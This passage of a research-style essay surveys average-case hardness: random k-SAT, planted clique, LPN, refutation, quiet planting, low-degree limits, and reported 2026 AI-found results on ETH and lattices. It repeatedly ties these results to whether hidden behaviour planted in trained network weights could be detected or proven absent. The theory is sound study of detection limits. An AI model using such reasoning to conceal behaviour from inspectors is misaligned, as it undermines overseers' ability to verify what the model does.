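| Simulated annealing | 4.045 | n² |
| Simulated annealing | 4.11 | n³ |
| Focused Metropolis search, a relative of WalkSAT | 4.20 | n |
| Focused Metropolis search | 4.22 | n² |
| Survey propagation | 4.25 | about n log n |
| Survey propagation with backtracking | about 4.267 | about n log n |
| *Solutions cease to exist* | *4.267* | |

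Being near the threshold is therefore not enough to make a random formula hard to solve. The gap between the density that algorithms reach and the threshold is also small at k = 4, where backtracking survey propagation reaches about 9.9 and the threshold is 9.93. At k = 5, simulated annealing reaches 19.4, and the threshold is 21.1. Comparing a neural network to a random constraint problem requires specifying the number of variables per constraint (k) as well as the density, because the large gaps appear in the theory of large k.

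Marino and colleagues also examined the solutions their program found. A variable in a solution is frozen if it has the same value in every solution in the same cluster. Frozen variables are hard to set because a program has to get all of them right at once. At high densities most solutions contain many frozen variables, but none of the solutions the program found for problems with a million variables contained any. The program succeeded by finding unusual solutions, so judging a problem by its typical solutions can make it look harder than it is.

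### Cliques that nobody planted

Karp's challenge is to beat greedy search by a constant factor on a purely random graph. The method must run in polynomial time and find cliques of size (1 + ε) log₂ n for some fixed ε > 0, however small.

The million-vertex graph, where greedy search stops at about 20 vertices, has many larger cliques. The expected number is 3 × 10³⁴ for cliques of 25 vertices and 4 × 10¹⁶ for cliques of 30. But they are a tiny fraction of all groups of those sizes, and only one group of 30 vertices in 10¹³¹ is a clique. A greedy clique of 20 gives little help in finding a larger one, because on average only about one other vertex is connected to all of its members.

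This difficulty differs from that of planted clique, where the graph determines a single answer and the task is to identify it. Here any of 10¹⁶ answers would do, but nobody planted them, and finding even one requires a search.

### The overlap gap

For some random problems, researchers can prove that a large class of algorithms fails, and the proof uses the distances between solutions. Take random k-SAT with k = 10 and 680 clauses per variable, a density at which solutions typically exist. The expected number of pairs of solutions that differ on a fraction x of the variables is

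2ⁿ · C(n, xn) · (1 − 2^(1−k) + 2^(−k)(1 − x)^k)^m.

The first factor counts assignments, the second counts the ways to change xn of an assignment's values, and the bracket is the probability that both assignments satisfy a random clause. For every x between 3 and 30 per cent, the result is exponentially small. So in almost every such formula, any two solutions differ on either fewer than 3 per cent of the variables or more than 30 per cent, which is called the overlap gap property.

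The gap defeats stable algorithms, meaning those whose output changes little when the input changes little:

1. Draw two independent formulas, and turn the first into the second by replacing one clause at a time.
2. Run the algorithm on every formula along the way. The first and last formulas are unrelated, and the same kind of counting shows that their solutions differ on more than 30 per cent of the variables.
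3. Compare each output with the first one. The difference starts at zero and ends above 30 per cent. A stable algorithm changes only a few values at each step, so at some point the difference must lie between 3 and 30 per cent.
4. The gap also holds between solutions of different formulas on this path. At that point, therefore, at least one of the two outputs is not a solution.

The survey *The Overlap Gap Property* (2021) counts algorithms based on low-degree polynomials as stable. According to Bresler and Huang, these include Fix and many message-passing methods with a limited number of rounds. Simulated annealing is stable if it makes a fixed number of passes over the variables, but the argument doesn't cover the longer runs that Angelini and colleagues studied.

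At k = 10, counting pairs reveals a gap only above about 630 clauses per variable, far beyond the 236 that Fix reaches. For very large k, the gap begins at about half the satisfiability threshold, which is still far above what Fix reaches. Bresler and Huang lowered the limit by considering larger collections of solutions. They proved that low-degree polynomials fail above 4.911 · 2^k ln k/k, within a constant factor of what Fix achieves. Their result is for large k. At k = 10 the formula gives 1,158, where no solutions exist, and it drops below the satisfiability threshold only from k = 22. Bresler and Huang also report a sharper result by Wein for independent sets in random graphs, where low-degree polynomials fail at every size above the one that known algorithms reach. An independent set becomes a clique when connected and unconnected pairs are swapped, so this result is close to Karp's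 question.

The argument does not apply to unstable algorithms. Angelini and colleagues mention XORSAT, which has an overlap gap but which Gaussian elimination solves easily. In random 3-SAT, typical solutions split into clusters at a density of 3.86, yet several methods still find solutions at well above that density. Clustering of typical solutions is a weaker condition than an overlap gap because it allows a small minority of solutions between the clusters, which an algorithm may be able to find.

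### Proving that a formula has no solution

Above the threshold, almost no formula has a satisfying assignment, so the task becomes refutation, in which the algorithm must find a proof that the particular formula it receives is unsatisfiable. Always answering "unsatisfiable" is not enough, because refutation allows no wrong answers and a few dense formulas are satisfiable.

One kind of proof uses averages. Write the values of a clause's three literals as a, b and c, with +1 for true and −1 for false. The expression (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c)/8 is 1 if the clause is violated and 0 otherwise. Its numerator expands to the constant 1 plus or minus each of seven terms: a, b, c, ab, ac, bc and abc. If an assignment satisfies every clause, the averages of these terms over all the clauses, with their signs from the expansion, must add up to −1, so at least one average must be 1/7 or more in absolute value.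 In a dense random formula no assignment makes any of the averages that large, but the algorithm has to certify this for all 2ⁿ assignments at once.

For single literals, the algorithm only has to count how often each variable appears with and without negation. For pairs, it can put the signs into an n × n matrix whose leading eigenvalue limits what any assignment can achieve, much as in the spectral method for cliques. Both methods work with a large constant number of clauses per variable. Products of three or more literals don't fit into such a matrix. For products of four, each row and column has to represent a pair of variables, so the matrix has n² rows, and its leading eigenvalue is informative only once there are about n² clauses. In general, known polynomial-time methods need about n^(k/2) clauses. For 3-SAT with n = 10,000, that is about a million clauses, ignoring constants and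 logarithms, while 43,000 are enough to make a solution unlikely.

Algorithms need fewer clauses if they have more time. In *Strongly Refuting Random CSPs Below the Spectral Threshold*, Raghavendra, Rao and Schramm (2016) give a method for certifying that no assignment satisfies more than a constant fraction of the clauses. For any δ between 0 and 1, it works at density n^((k/2−1)(1−δ)) in time exp(n^δ), again up to logarithms. In the example with 10,000 variables, 100,000 clauses would require about e¹⁰⁰ steps. This trade-off matches proven limits on the sum-of-squares method, a powerful general technique that searches for proofs made of polynomial inequalities.

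In 2002, Uriel Feige conjectured that refutation remains hard even at constant density. As *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) states it, his hypothesis is that for a large enough constant C, no efficient algorithm refutes random 3-SAT formulas with n variables and Cn clauses. The paper also describes a stronger assumption, covering other kinds of constraint and larger numbers of clauses, which researchers used to argue that several learning problems are hard. *How to refute a random CSP* (2015) contradicted that assumption by giving an efficient refutation algorithm.

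*Strong Refutation for Random Quantum 3-SAT at Constant Density* (Chan and Xu, 2026) disproves the quantum counterpart of Feige's hypothesis, but not the hypothesis itself. It gives an ordinary polynomial-time algorithm that refutes random constraints on quantum states at constant density. The algorithm relies on the fact that quantum constraints need not commute, meaning that the order in which they are applied can matter. Classical constraints always commute, so the method doesn't work on them.

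Support for the hypothesis comes mostly from limits on particular kinds of proof. *Sum of squares lower bounds for refuting any CSP* (2017) cites a result of Chvátal and Szemerédi about resolution, a proof method that derives new clauses by combining two clauses that contain opposite literals. They showed that at any sufficiently large constant density, resolution proofs that a random formula has no solution are exponentially long.

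That limit applies only to resolution. In October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm that counts a formula's solutions, and a count of zero is a refutation. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) reports OpenAI's bound on the running time, 2^O(n/√log n) at bounded density, and works out the constants in the proof. For random 3-SAT at the threshold, the proof guarantees no improvement on trying every assignment unless n has more than 500 billion digits when written in binary. OpenAI's bound would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that 3-SAT requires exponential time, but not Feige's hypothesis, which is about polynomial time.

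Short proofs that a random formula is unsatisfiable may not even exist. *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (2026) assumes that for every power n^c there is a clause length k at which no efficient randomised checker can certify that random formulas with n^c clauses are unsatisfiable, even with help from an all-powerful but untrusted prover. If this is right, it cannot be true that nearly all of these formulas have short proofs of unsatisfiability. In planted clique, by contrast, the clique is itself a short proof. The principle that outrageous coincidences have explanations doesn't help here, because the counting argument already predicts that a dense random formula has no solution. Certifying that a network lacks some behaviour could be hard in the same way if the behaviour is absent for no particular reason.

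### Hiding a solution quietly

A sampler can also produce dense formulas that do have a solution, by choosing a random assignment first and drawing only clauses that it satisfies. This naive method makes the solution easy to recover. A 3-SAT clause has eight possible patterns of true and false literals, and the method excludes only the one with three false literals, so each literal is true in four of the remaining seven. Each variable therefore appears more often in the form that the chosen assignment makes true. At 100 clauses per variable, a majority vote over a variable's 300 or so appearances gives the right value about 99 per cent of the time.

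Quiet planting removes this bias. For k = 3, the sampler uses only the four patterns with one or three true literals, each equally often. Every literal is then true half the time, and any two literals in a clause take all four combinations equally often, as in a null formula. Only the combination of all three literals carries information about the solution. *Quiet Planting for k-SAT, Multiple Solutions of Arbitrary Geometry* (Ahmadi, Banihashem and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several hidden solutions, with any chosen pattern of differences between them.

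Requiring an odd number of true literals in a clause gives a linear equation over bits, so Gaussian elimination solves these formulas. Ahmadi and colleagues point out that a little noise prevents this. For instance, mixing in some ordinary random clauses turns the task into the sparse version of LPN. The hidden assignment then violates about one in eight of the added clauses, so it satisfies nearly all of the formula's clauses but not every one.

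The evidence that such planting is quiet concerns statistical query algorithms, which receive estimates of averages over the clauses but never see an individual clause. Ahmadi and colleagues report that these algorithms need about n^(k/2) clauses to distinguish quietly planted formulas from null ones. The same barrier applies to refutation, and any method for refutation also gives one for detection. So if no efficient algorithm can detect noisy quiet planting, none can certify that no assignment satisfies nearly all the clauses of a null formula.

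Hidden solutions can also be much harder to find than natural ones. Schwardt and Budich (2026), in *Targeting Clause Type Distributions*, tested solvers on 3-SAT formulas with a planted solution and five clauses per variable, where natural solutions don't occur. In the hardest formulas, the hidden solution made exactly half of the literals true, which removes the majority-vote signal. Established solvers could handle only about 500 variables. A new local search reached about 1,500 by aiming for the right proportions of clauses with one, two and three true literals. When the hidden solution made an average of 1.6 literals per clause true instead of 1.5, the new search solved every formula with up to 10,000 variables. Survey propagation, which handles huge formulas without a planted solution, could assign values to only a handful of variables for either kind of formula.

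If quiet planting succeeds, no efficient observer can tell an instance with a secret from one without, so failing to find a secret doesn't show that there is none. The two kinds of instance differ in what the sampler knows, which is also what separates Minicrypt from Pessiland.

In k-SAT, however, the obvious way to plant a solution leaves a trace that simple counting can detect. Planting one quietly requires deliberately balancing the patterns of true and false literals. Planted clique needs no such balancing when the clique is small. Training puts structure into a network's weights without anyone balancing the traces it leaves, so the naive version of planted k-SAT may be as good a comparison as the quiet one.

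## How strong the evidence of hardness is

Nobody has proved that planted clique, LPN or random k-SAT is hard. Researchers believe they are because reductions tie these problems to others, theorems rule out large families of algorithms, and decades of attacks have failed. All three kinds of evidence have misled people, most recently in late 2026.

### What a reduction transfers

A reduction from problem A to problem B is a procedure for solving A using any solver for B, so if A is hard, B must be hard too. The most valuable reductions for random problems turn an arbitrary instance of A into random-looking instances of B. An algorithm that works only on typical instances of B would then be enough to solve every instance of A.

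The best example comes from lattices. A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of some basis vectors, and the basic worst-case task is to find a short nonzero vector in it. The matching random problem, learning with errors (LWE), resembles LPN, but the arithmetic is modulo a number q larger than 2, and nearly every label is off by a small amount instead of a few labels being wrong. Oded Regev proved in 2005 that an efficient algorithm for typical LWE instances would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for finding fairly short vectors in every lattice.

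Regev's theorem shows that if typical LWE instances are easy, then the lattice task is easy even on the worst lattices, so drawing instances at random introduces no weakness of its own. But nobody has proved that the lattice task is hard, and there are good reasons to think it is not even NP-hard at the degree of approximation the theorem requires.

Reductions to LPN are much weaker. The natural approach is to add together random groups of equations from an arbitrary noisy system, in the hope that the sums look like fresh random equations. Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN*, explain why this approach can tolerate little noise. Each group needs roughly n/log n equations, because there are too few smaller groups to cover all 2ⁿ possible strings. For n = 1,024, that is about 100 equations. If 1 per cent of the original labels are wrong,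 a sum of 100 is right 57 per cent of the time, which is good enough for the reduction. But the original system is already easy to solve at that noise level, since about one in 30,000 draws of 1,024 equations contains no errors. If 10 per cent of the labels are wrong, the original system may be hard, but the probability that a sum is right is only 10⁻¹⁰ above one half.

Their own reduction uses far shorter sums. It requires only that the sums look random to efficient algorithms, not that they be random. Suppose someone feeds such sums to an LPN solver. If the solver succeeds, it has decoded the original system. If it fails, its failure shows that the sums differ from random equations, and noticing this difference amounts to solving a decoding problem for the dual code, which consists of the strings that overlap every codeword in an even number of places. With one of the paper's choices of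 parameters and n = 1,024, a sum contains about 16 equations and raises the noise rate from 1/512 to about 1/32, or 1/√n. Public-key encryption from LPN needs noise of about that order, and earlier reductions could not reach it. (At this size the starting problem is trivial, so the figures only illustrate the arithmetic.)

The result of Aggarwal and colleagues depends on an unfamiliar assumption, that no efficient algorithms can handle both an arbitrary code and its dual. They know of no independent study of this assumption. The code in the starting problem can be arbitrary, but the noise must be random, so the starting problem is not a worst case in every respect.

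Another kind of reduction addresses algorithms that succeed only occasionally. Aggarwal, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for (Sparse) LPN*, combine k independent LPN instances with short secrets by joining their strings end to end and adding their labels. The result is one instance with a secret k times as long and, when the noise is low, a noise rate about k times as high. Suppose an algorithm solves one long instance in a thousand. To solve a particular short instance, we can combine it with k − 1 fresh ones, run the algorithm, check the answer against the labels, and repeat with new fresh instances if it fails. With k at around 70, ignoring constants, this works for about 90 per cent of short instances. So if at least a tenth of short instances are hard, nearly all long ones are.

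That result supports the strong form of the average-case conjecture, in which algorithms fail on typical instances and not just on a few. But it assumes hardness on random instances and doesn't explain why any of them are hard. The equivalences that Hirahara and Shimizu proved for planted clique have the same limitation. They show that several versions of the conjecture are either all true or all false, but nobody has derived any of those versions from a separate, better-tested assumption.

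Many reductions one might expect are also missing. Hsieh, Kane and colleagues (2026) mention in *Rigorous Implications of the Low-Degree Heuristic* that nobody has reduced refuting random 4-SAT to refuting random 3-SAT when the number of clauses is n raised to a power greater than 1. In the worst case, converting between the two is a textbook exercise. For random formulas, the converted formula must also have the right distribution, and the usual conversions leave obvious signs that it was not drawn at random. A reduction from planted clique to a question about trained networks would face a severe form of this difficulty, because it would have to output weights distributed like those that training produces.

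### Ruling out families of algorithms

Since theorists cannot rule out every efficient algorithm, they prove that particular families fail. Three families appear most often in this literature: statistical query algorithms, which use only averages over the data; sum-of-squares algorithms, which search for a proof in about n^d steps if the inequalities have degree at most d; and low-degree polynomials. A low-degree polynomial is a sum of products, each involving only a few entries of the input. Wein gives the example of counting triangles in a graph, which takes a polynomial of degree 3.

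In *Multiple Planted Structures Below √n* (2026), Mosievskiy and Reyzin prove limits on sum-of-squares and statistical queries for graphs with several planted cliques. To show that sum-of-squares fails, they take a purely random graph on n vertices and assign a fake average to every product of at most d variables, where each variable records whether a given vertex belongs to a given clique. These averages pass every test that a degree-d proof can apply to genuine averages over t separate cliques of k vertices each, although the graph contains no such cliques. The construction works when the total size kt is smaller than √n by a factor of a small power of n, for degrees up to a small multiple of log n. Low-degree sum-of-squares therefore cannot certify that a random graph lacks cliques of nearly √n vertices, even though its largest clique has only about 2 log₂ n.

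Mosievskiy and Reyzin study statistical queries for detecting bicliques, which are pairs of k-vertex groups with every connection between the two groups. Again, no polynomial number of queries detects t bicliques when kt is below √n by a factor of any fixed power of n, so splitting the hidden structure into many pieces does not make it easier to detect in this range. For larger kt, they conjecture that detection becomes possible when tk² reaches n. In a graph of a million vertices, 100 cliques of 100 vertices meet this condition. Together they add about 250,000 connections, or 0.7 of a standard deviation in the total number of connections. Finding the individual cliques may remain hard even when detecting their presence is easy.

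### Where the square root comes from

The low-degree calculation for planted clique, as before, gives each connected pair of vertices the value +1 and each unconnected pair −1. A pattern is a set of pairs, and its product is the result of multiplying their values. Every polynomial in these values is a weighted sum of such products, and its degree is the largest number of pairs in any pattern it uses.

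The degree-D advantage, as Hsieh and colleagues define it, is the largest value that a polynomial f of degree at most D can achieve for

(mean of f on planted instances − mean of f on null instances) / (standard deviation of f on null instances).

The low-degree heuristic predicts that detection is hard if this shrinks to zero as n grows. For planted clique, the calculation goes as follows.

1. In a null graph, every product averages zero and different products are uncorrelated. The variance of f is therefore the sum of its squared weights.
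2. In a planted graph, consider a pattern that touches v vertices. If all of them are in the clique, its product is 1. Otherwise at least one of its pairs is still a coin toss, so the product averages zero. The overall average is the probability that all v vertices are in the clique, about (k/n)^v.
3. The best weights are proportional to these averages. With those weights, the squared advantage is the sum of (k/n)^(2v) over all patterns with at most D pairs.
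4. There are about n^v/v! ways to choose v vertices. If g(v) patterns touch all v of them, patterns of this size contribute about g(v)/v! · (k²/n)^v.

Each additional vertex multiplies the number of choices by n and the squared signal by (k/n)². The net factor is k²/n, which is below 1 exactly when k is below √n. The table shows contributions for a graph of a million vertices, where √n is 1,000.

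| Vertices in the pattern | Patterns g(v) | Contribution at k = 100 | Contribution at k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.7 |
| 4 | 41 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.7 |
| 5 | 768 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6.4 |
| 6 | 27,449 | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 38 |

At k = 100, a single connection contributes the most among small patterns. The square root of its contribution is 0.007, which is the 2,500 extra connections divided by the standard deviation of 350,000. Slightly larger patterns add almost nothing, but the number of patterns grows so fast with size that the contributions stop shrinking at about 11 vertices and exceed 1 a little beyond 20. The clique becomes detectable at that size, which is expected because the graph determines the clique. But those patterns typically contain over 100 pairs, and there are about 10¹²⁰ ways to place 20 vertices in the graph.

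For large n and k = n^(½−ε), the whole sum tends to zero if D stays well below log² n. This range includes the degrees most relevant to polynomial-time algorithms, because spectral methods behave like polynomials of degree about log n. A polynomial of degree about 2 log₂² n can count cliques too large to occur by chance, which amounts to exhaustive search.

The three families are closely related, so their agreement is weaker evidence of hardness than it looks. Hsieh and colleagues recount that researchers arrived at the low-degree heuristic by studying the fake averages in sum-of-squares proofs. Mosievskiy and Reyzin describe statistical queries and low-degree polynomials as nearly equivalent under further assumptions. An algorithm that escapes one of these limits is therefore likely to escape the others.

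### Algorithms that escape

Gaussian elimination is the standard example of an algorithm that solves a problem the heuristic predicts is hard. In LPN without noise, if the secret is random, the sum of the labels in a group of samples is a fair coin toss, and so carries no information, unless the strings in the group sum to zero. With n = 512 and 1,024 samples, the smallest group that sums to zero almost certainly has more than 100 members. A polynomial that multiplies fewer than 100 labels at a time therefore gets essentially no information from them. The heuristic predicts that the problem is hard, but Gaussian elimination solves it in about 10⁸ steps.

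Statistical queries fail on the same problem. The labels from any two different secrets agree on half of all strings, so any one query has almost the same answer for nearly all of the 2⁵¹² secrets.

Random XORSAT, the sparse version without noise, can be solved in polynomial time, but it looks hard by even more measures. Gaussian elimination finds a solution if one exists, proves that there is none otherwise, and detects planted solutions. Yet the problem has an overlap gap. Low-degree sum-of-squares proofs cannot show that a system with more equations than unknowns has no solution, and low-degree polynomials cannot detect a planted solution unless there are about n^(k/2) equations.

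Lattice reduction can also succeed where low-degree polynomials fail. These methods find short vectors in a lattice, and the best-known algorithm, by Lenstra, Lenstra and Lovász, also finds small whole numbers that satisfy a linear equation with real coefficients. Suppose n + 1 samples in n-dimensional space are Gaussian, except that along one hidden direction every sample has coordinate exactly +1 or −1. Low-degree polynomials need about n² samples to find the direction. But any n + 1 vectors in n dimensions satisfy a linear relation c₁x₁ + … + cₙ₊₁xₙ₊₁ = 0, whose coefficients are easy to compute. Along the hidden direction, the relation becomes c₁s₁ + … + cₙ₊₁sₙ₊₁ = 0, where every s is +1 or −1. Lattice reduction finds these signs if the samples are precise enough, and the signs reveal the direction.

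Small errors in the data make both methods fail. At a noise rate of 1/8, a sum of 100 labels is correct with probability only about 10⁻¹³ above one half, and with slight errors in the samples, the equation for the signs no longer holds. Samuel Hopkins therefore added noise to the planted instances when he turned the low-degree heuristic into a formal conjecture in 2018. He also required the distribution to be symmetric under relabelling, as planted clique is. Hsieh and colleagues explain that both conditions are necessary, since error-correcting codes provide counterexamples when the symmetry is missing.

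In a natural extension of Hopkins's conjecture to slower algorithms, the failure of higher-degree polynomials would rule out quasi-polynomial running times. In 2025, researchers disproved this version with a carefully constructed detection problem that satisfies both conditions. The result does not affect planted clique or the other problems that people had studied for their own sake, and the claim about polynomial time is still open.

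Noisy k-XOR is a more natural example of the heuristic failing. For k = 5 and a noise rate of n^(−0.7), the threshold for both low-degree polynomials and sum-of-squares is n^2.5 equations, but Bangachev's algorithm succeeds with slightly more than n^1.9. He calls such lower bounds meaningless for this problem because they don't cover simple algorithms that rely on elimination. The sum-of-squares bound is strictly about refutation, and could still be correct for that task. The result doesn't contradict Hopkins's conjecture, which assumes a constant noise rate, because the rate here shrinks as n grows. But researchers often apply the heuristic without checking how much noise the instances contain.

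Bangachev's algorithm also shows that the record of attacks can be incomplete. It extends a method for k = 3 that Noga Alon and Uriel Feige published in 2009. Cryptographers worked on sparse LPN for years without noticing the connection, which Bangachev found with the help of AI.

### What a vanishing advantage proves

Even where the heuristic is reliable, its meaning is not entirely clear. A vanishing advantage means that no low-degree polynomial's average differs noticeably between planted and null instances, relative to its spread on null instances. The polynomial's distribution could still differ. For example, it could be +1 or −1 with equal probability on null instances and always 0 on planted ones, so that its average is 0 on both.

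Hsieh and colleagues prove the first theorems that close this gap for some kinds of data, assuming in every case that a constant amount of noise has been added.

- If the data are a list of n bits and the planted distribution is symmetric, a vanishing advantage at degrees of order log n means that no algorithm of any kind can tell noisy planted instances from null ones. With such strong symmetry, only the number of 1s can matter.
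- If the data are a list of n real numbers, no test based on symmetric polynomials of degree up to about log n/log log n works.
- If the data are a matrix, which is the case closest to planted clique, no test based on the count of a single pattern of constant size works.

The result for matrices covers sparse principal component analysis, where the task is to detect a faint signal shared by a few rows and columns of a random matrix. Suppose the signal involves n^0.4 coordinates and has strength n^0.3. A search with unlimited computing time could detect it at any strength well above n^0.2, while known efficient algorithms need a strength of about n^0.4. The new theorem proves that counting any fixed small pattern fails to detect this signal. It doesn't rule out spectral methods, because that would require the same result for patterns of size log n. So the strongest rigorous result for matrices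 doesn't yet cover the algorithms people use, although separate arguments rule out many of them for particular problems.

The heuristic has nevertheless matched the best known algorithms for planted clique, planted colouring, sparse principal component analysis and many other problems. It is trustworthy for noisy, symmetric problems like these. Applying it to trained networks is harder because the calculation needs an explicit planted distribution, an explicit null distribution and the average of every pattern under both. Nobody has such a description for trained weights.

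### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Before October 2026, the Exponential Time Hypothesis was among the most widely used assumptions in complexity theory. The hypothesis is that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some constant c > 0, on the worst formulas with n variables. OpenAI announced a refutation by its model on 26 October, and Anthropic published another refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), a day later. An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input. Like OpenAI's algorithm, it counts a formula's solutions. Both companies produced proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

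The notation 2^o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than n. In OpenAI's bound, 2^O(n/√log n), the divisor √log₂ n is only about 4.5 at a million variables, so ignoring the hidden constant, the exponent falls from 1,000,000 to about 224,000. Taking the constants into account, Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's parameters that the algorithm tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. For random 3-SAT, Dias and Lima worked out that a saving is guaranteed only at much larger sizes still.

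The new bound does not refute the average-case conjectures because they concern different running times. The planted clique conjecture and Feige's hypothesis rule out only polynomial-time algorithms, and a quasi-polynomial algorithm for planted clique was already known. The running time for LPN is closer to the new bound, but BKW has solved LPN in time 2^O(n/log n) since 2003, which is already faster than OpenAI's algorithm for 3-SAT. Rewriting LPN as a 3-SAT formula would not help solve it faster. An equation with n/2 unknowns needs about that many extra variables, so a system of n equations becomes a formula with around n² variables, and an algorithm that takes 2^o(n²) steps may be slower than trying all 2^n secrets.

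The refutation does mean that results that assumed the hypothesis are no longer evidence of hardness. Szeider notes that every lower bound conditional on it now rests on a false assumption. All reductions have this weakness, because they transfer hardness only if the problem they start from is hard.

The refutation also affects how strongly failed attacks count as evidence of hardness. The main evidence for the Exponential Time Hypothesis was that nobody had found a substantially better algorithm, and the evidence for LPN and planted clique is partly of the same kind. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson reports that the refutation lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 per cent. His confidence rose to 96 per cent in November, when Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. AI systems have therefore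 both weakened and strengthened the case for hardness.

A larger adjustment may be right for conjectures with a shorter history than P ≠ NP. *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* (Gasarch, 2026) gives an example from geometry. In 2018, Aubrey de Grey used a graph with 1,581 vertices to show that colouring the plane takes at least five colours if points exactly one unit apart must have different colours. Gasarch expected any further progress to come from a search for a larger graph, but OpenAI's proof that at least six colours are necessary used a completely different approach. When human researchers fail for a long time to solve a problem, this shows that their usual methods do not work, but it is weaker evidence about methods they rarely tried.

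### Lattices with and without structure

A month later, the lattice problems gave a more direct test of an average-case assumption. Some cryptographic lattices are generic, while others have algebraic structure that makes keys smaller and computation faster. In the most common structured kind, one vector with n entries generates n − 1 others by shifting its entries and changing the sign of those that wrap around. These n vectors form a block, and a lattice of rank k combines k such blocks. The US post-quantum standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which are designed to resist attacks by future quantum computers, rely on structured lattices.

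On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found with unreleased Claude models, that solves some structured lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. The running time is n^O(log n) when the number of blocks is fixed, according to *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry. Researchers had expected the security of these lattices against quantum attacks to grow much faster with block length.

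The standards are safe from this attack. They keep n at 256 and increase security by adding blocks, and the algorithm scales badly with the number of blocks, k, because the exponent of n grows polynomially in k. CIRG found that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the best practical attacks treat the lattices as if they had no special structure.

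Anthropic found no better classical or quantum attack on generic lattices. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention, not a reason to worry* (Otto, 2026) reports that three further papers in the release strengthened confidence in this slower alternative. CIRG regards the lack of a better attack as meaningful support for generic lattices. That seems right, because the same models weakened the structured problem, so their failure on the generic one is more informative than a failure by models that had never broken anything. How much more informative it is depends on how much effort went into the attacks, and CIRG asked AI companies to disclose this effort for each system, along with which systems resisted attack.

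CIRG also mentions recent classical attacks on structured lattices that take slightly less than exponential time and use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. So the refutation has already affected some problems on random instances, but has not made them easy.

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly said that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies are withholding the methods, so outsiders cannot yet judge what the weaknesses imply for other hardness assumptions.

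### Whether hidden algebra is usually to blame

These episodes suggest that hardness assumptions usually fail because the problem has algebraic structure that their proponents overlooked or underestimated. XORSAT, the hidden ±1 direction, the counterexamples from error-correcting codes, and structured lattices all fit this pattern. If the pattern held generally, we could be more confident that problems without such structure, like planted clique, are hard.

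A search by AI agents gives it partial support. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026) had agents generate many possible attacks on published cryptographic schemes and kept only those that passed exact tests. Eight schemes failed to do what their designers had claimed. One common cause was a public algebraic operation that exposed a relation the scheme needed to hide, which in one encryption scheme let the agents decrypt messages from a single ciphertext. The other common cause was that some quantity did not have the distribution the designers said it had. None of the attacks broke the underlying hard problem, so they are evidence more about how schemes fail than about how hardness assumptions fail.

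Several hardness assumptions failed for reasons unrelated to hidden algebra. *How to refute a random CSP* overturned an assumption about random constraints using averages and eigenvalues. A majority vote breaks naive planting in k-SAT. Survey propagation solves random 3-SAT close to the threshold, where the properties of typical solutions had suggested the problem was hard. The algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis work on every 3-SAT formula, so they do not depend on special structure in the input.

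LWE without added structure is a borderline case. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) proves that, for two ranges of modulus and error size, slightly more than n samples are enough to distinguish LWE from random data in time 2^Θ(n/ln ln n). The algorithm does not exploit any relation between the samples, and the analysis does not cover the structured version behind ML-KEM. But LWE samples are linear equations, and the algorithm uses a lattice that would not exist without that linearity. BKW also depends on linearity. Both algorithms reduce the running time only slightly, and it remains far from polynomial.

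The rule therefore works best for one kind of failure, in which an exact method solves a problem that looked hard by every statistical measure. A little noise usually prevents this. But noise doesn't hide statistical traces like those that naive planting leaves, because averaging over enough data removes the noise. Trained networks seem more exposed to failures from such traces, since training fits weights to data approximately and doesn't require them to satisfy exact equations.

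## Which questions about a network stay hard when its weights are visible

Theorists have proved that neural networks can be hard to learn, under assumptions much like those behind the random problems above. Their proofs assume the learner sees only a network's inputs and outputs. Someone inspecting a trained network also has its weights, which may directly reveal information that is hard to infer from examples. This is the main weakness of the analogy between random problems and trained networks.

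### Learning a network from its outputs

In the networks these proofs describe, each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and a constant, and replaces the total with zero if it is negative (the ReLU function). A hidden layer is a row of neurons between the input and the output. The learner receives random inputs, each a list x of d independent Gaussian numbers, and the network's output for each. It must then predict the outputs for new inputs, but it doesn't have to recover the weights.

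*On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Li, Zadik and Zampetakis, 2024) shows that a network with one hidden layer can be hard to learn in this setting, although a single neuron is easy. Each of the hard networks has a secret direction w, and its output oscillates as ⟨w,x⟩ increases, completing at least 2√d cycles per unit. With d = 400, that is 40 cycles for each standard deviation of ⟨w,x⟩, so a guess at w that is wrong by three degrees gives useless predictions. The outputs also have a little Gaussian noise. An efficient algorithm that predicted them even slightly better than a constant guess would give an efficient quantum algorithm for estimating the length of the shortest vector in any lattice, to within a polynomial factor. The result therefore depends on this problem being hard for generic lattices, for which Anthropic's models found no better attack in November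 2026. It applies to networks with slightly more than √(d log d) hidden neurons.

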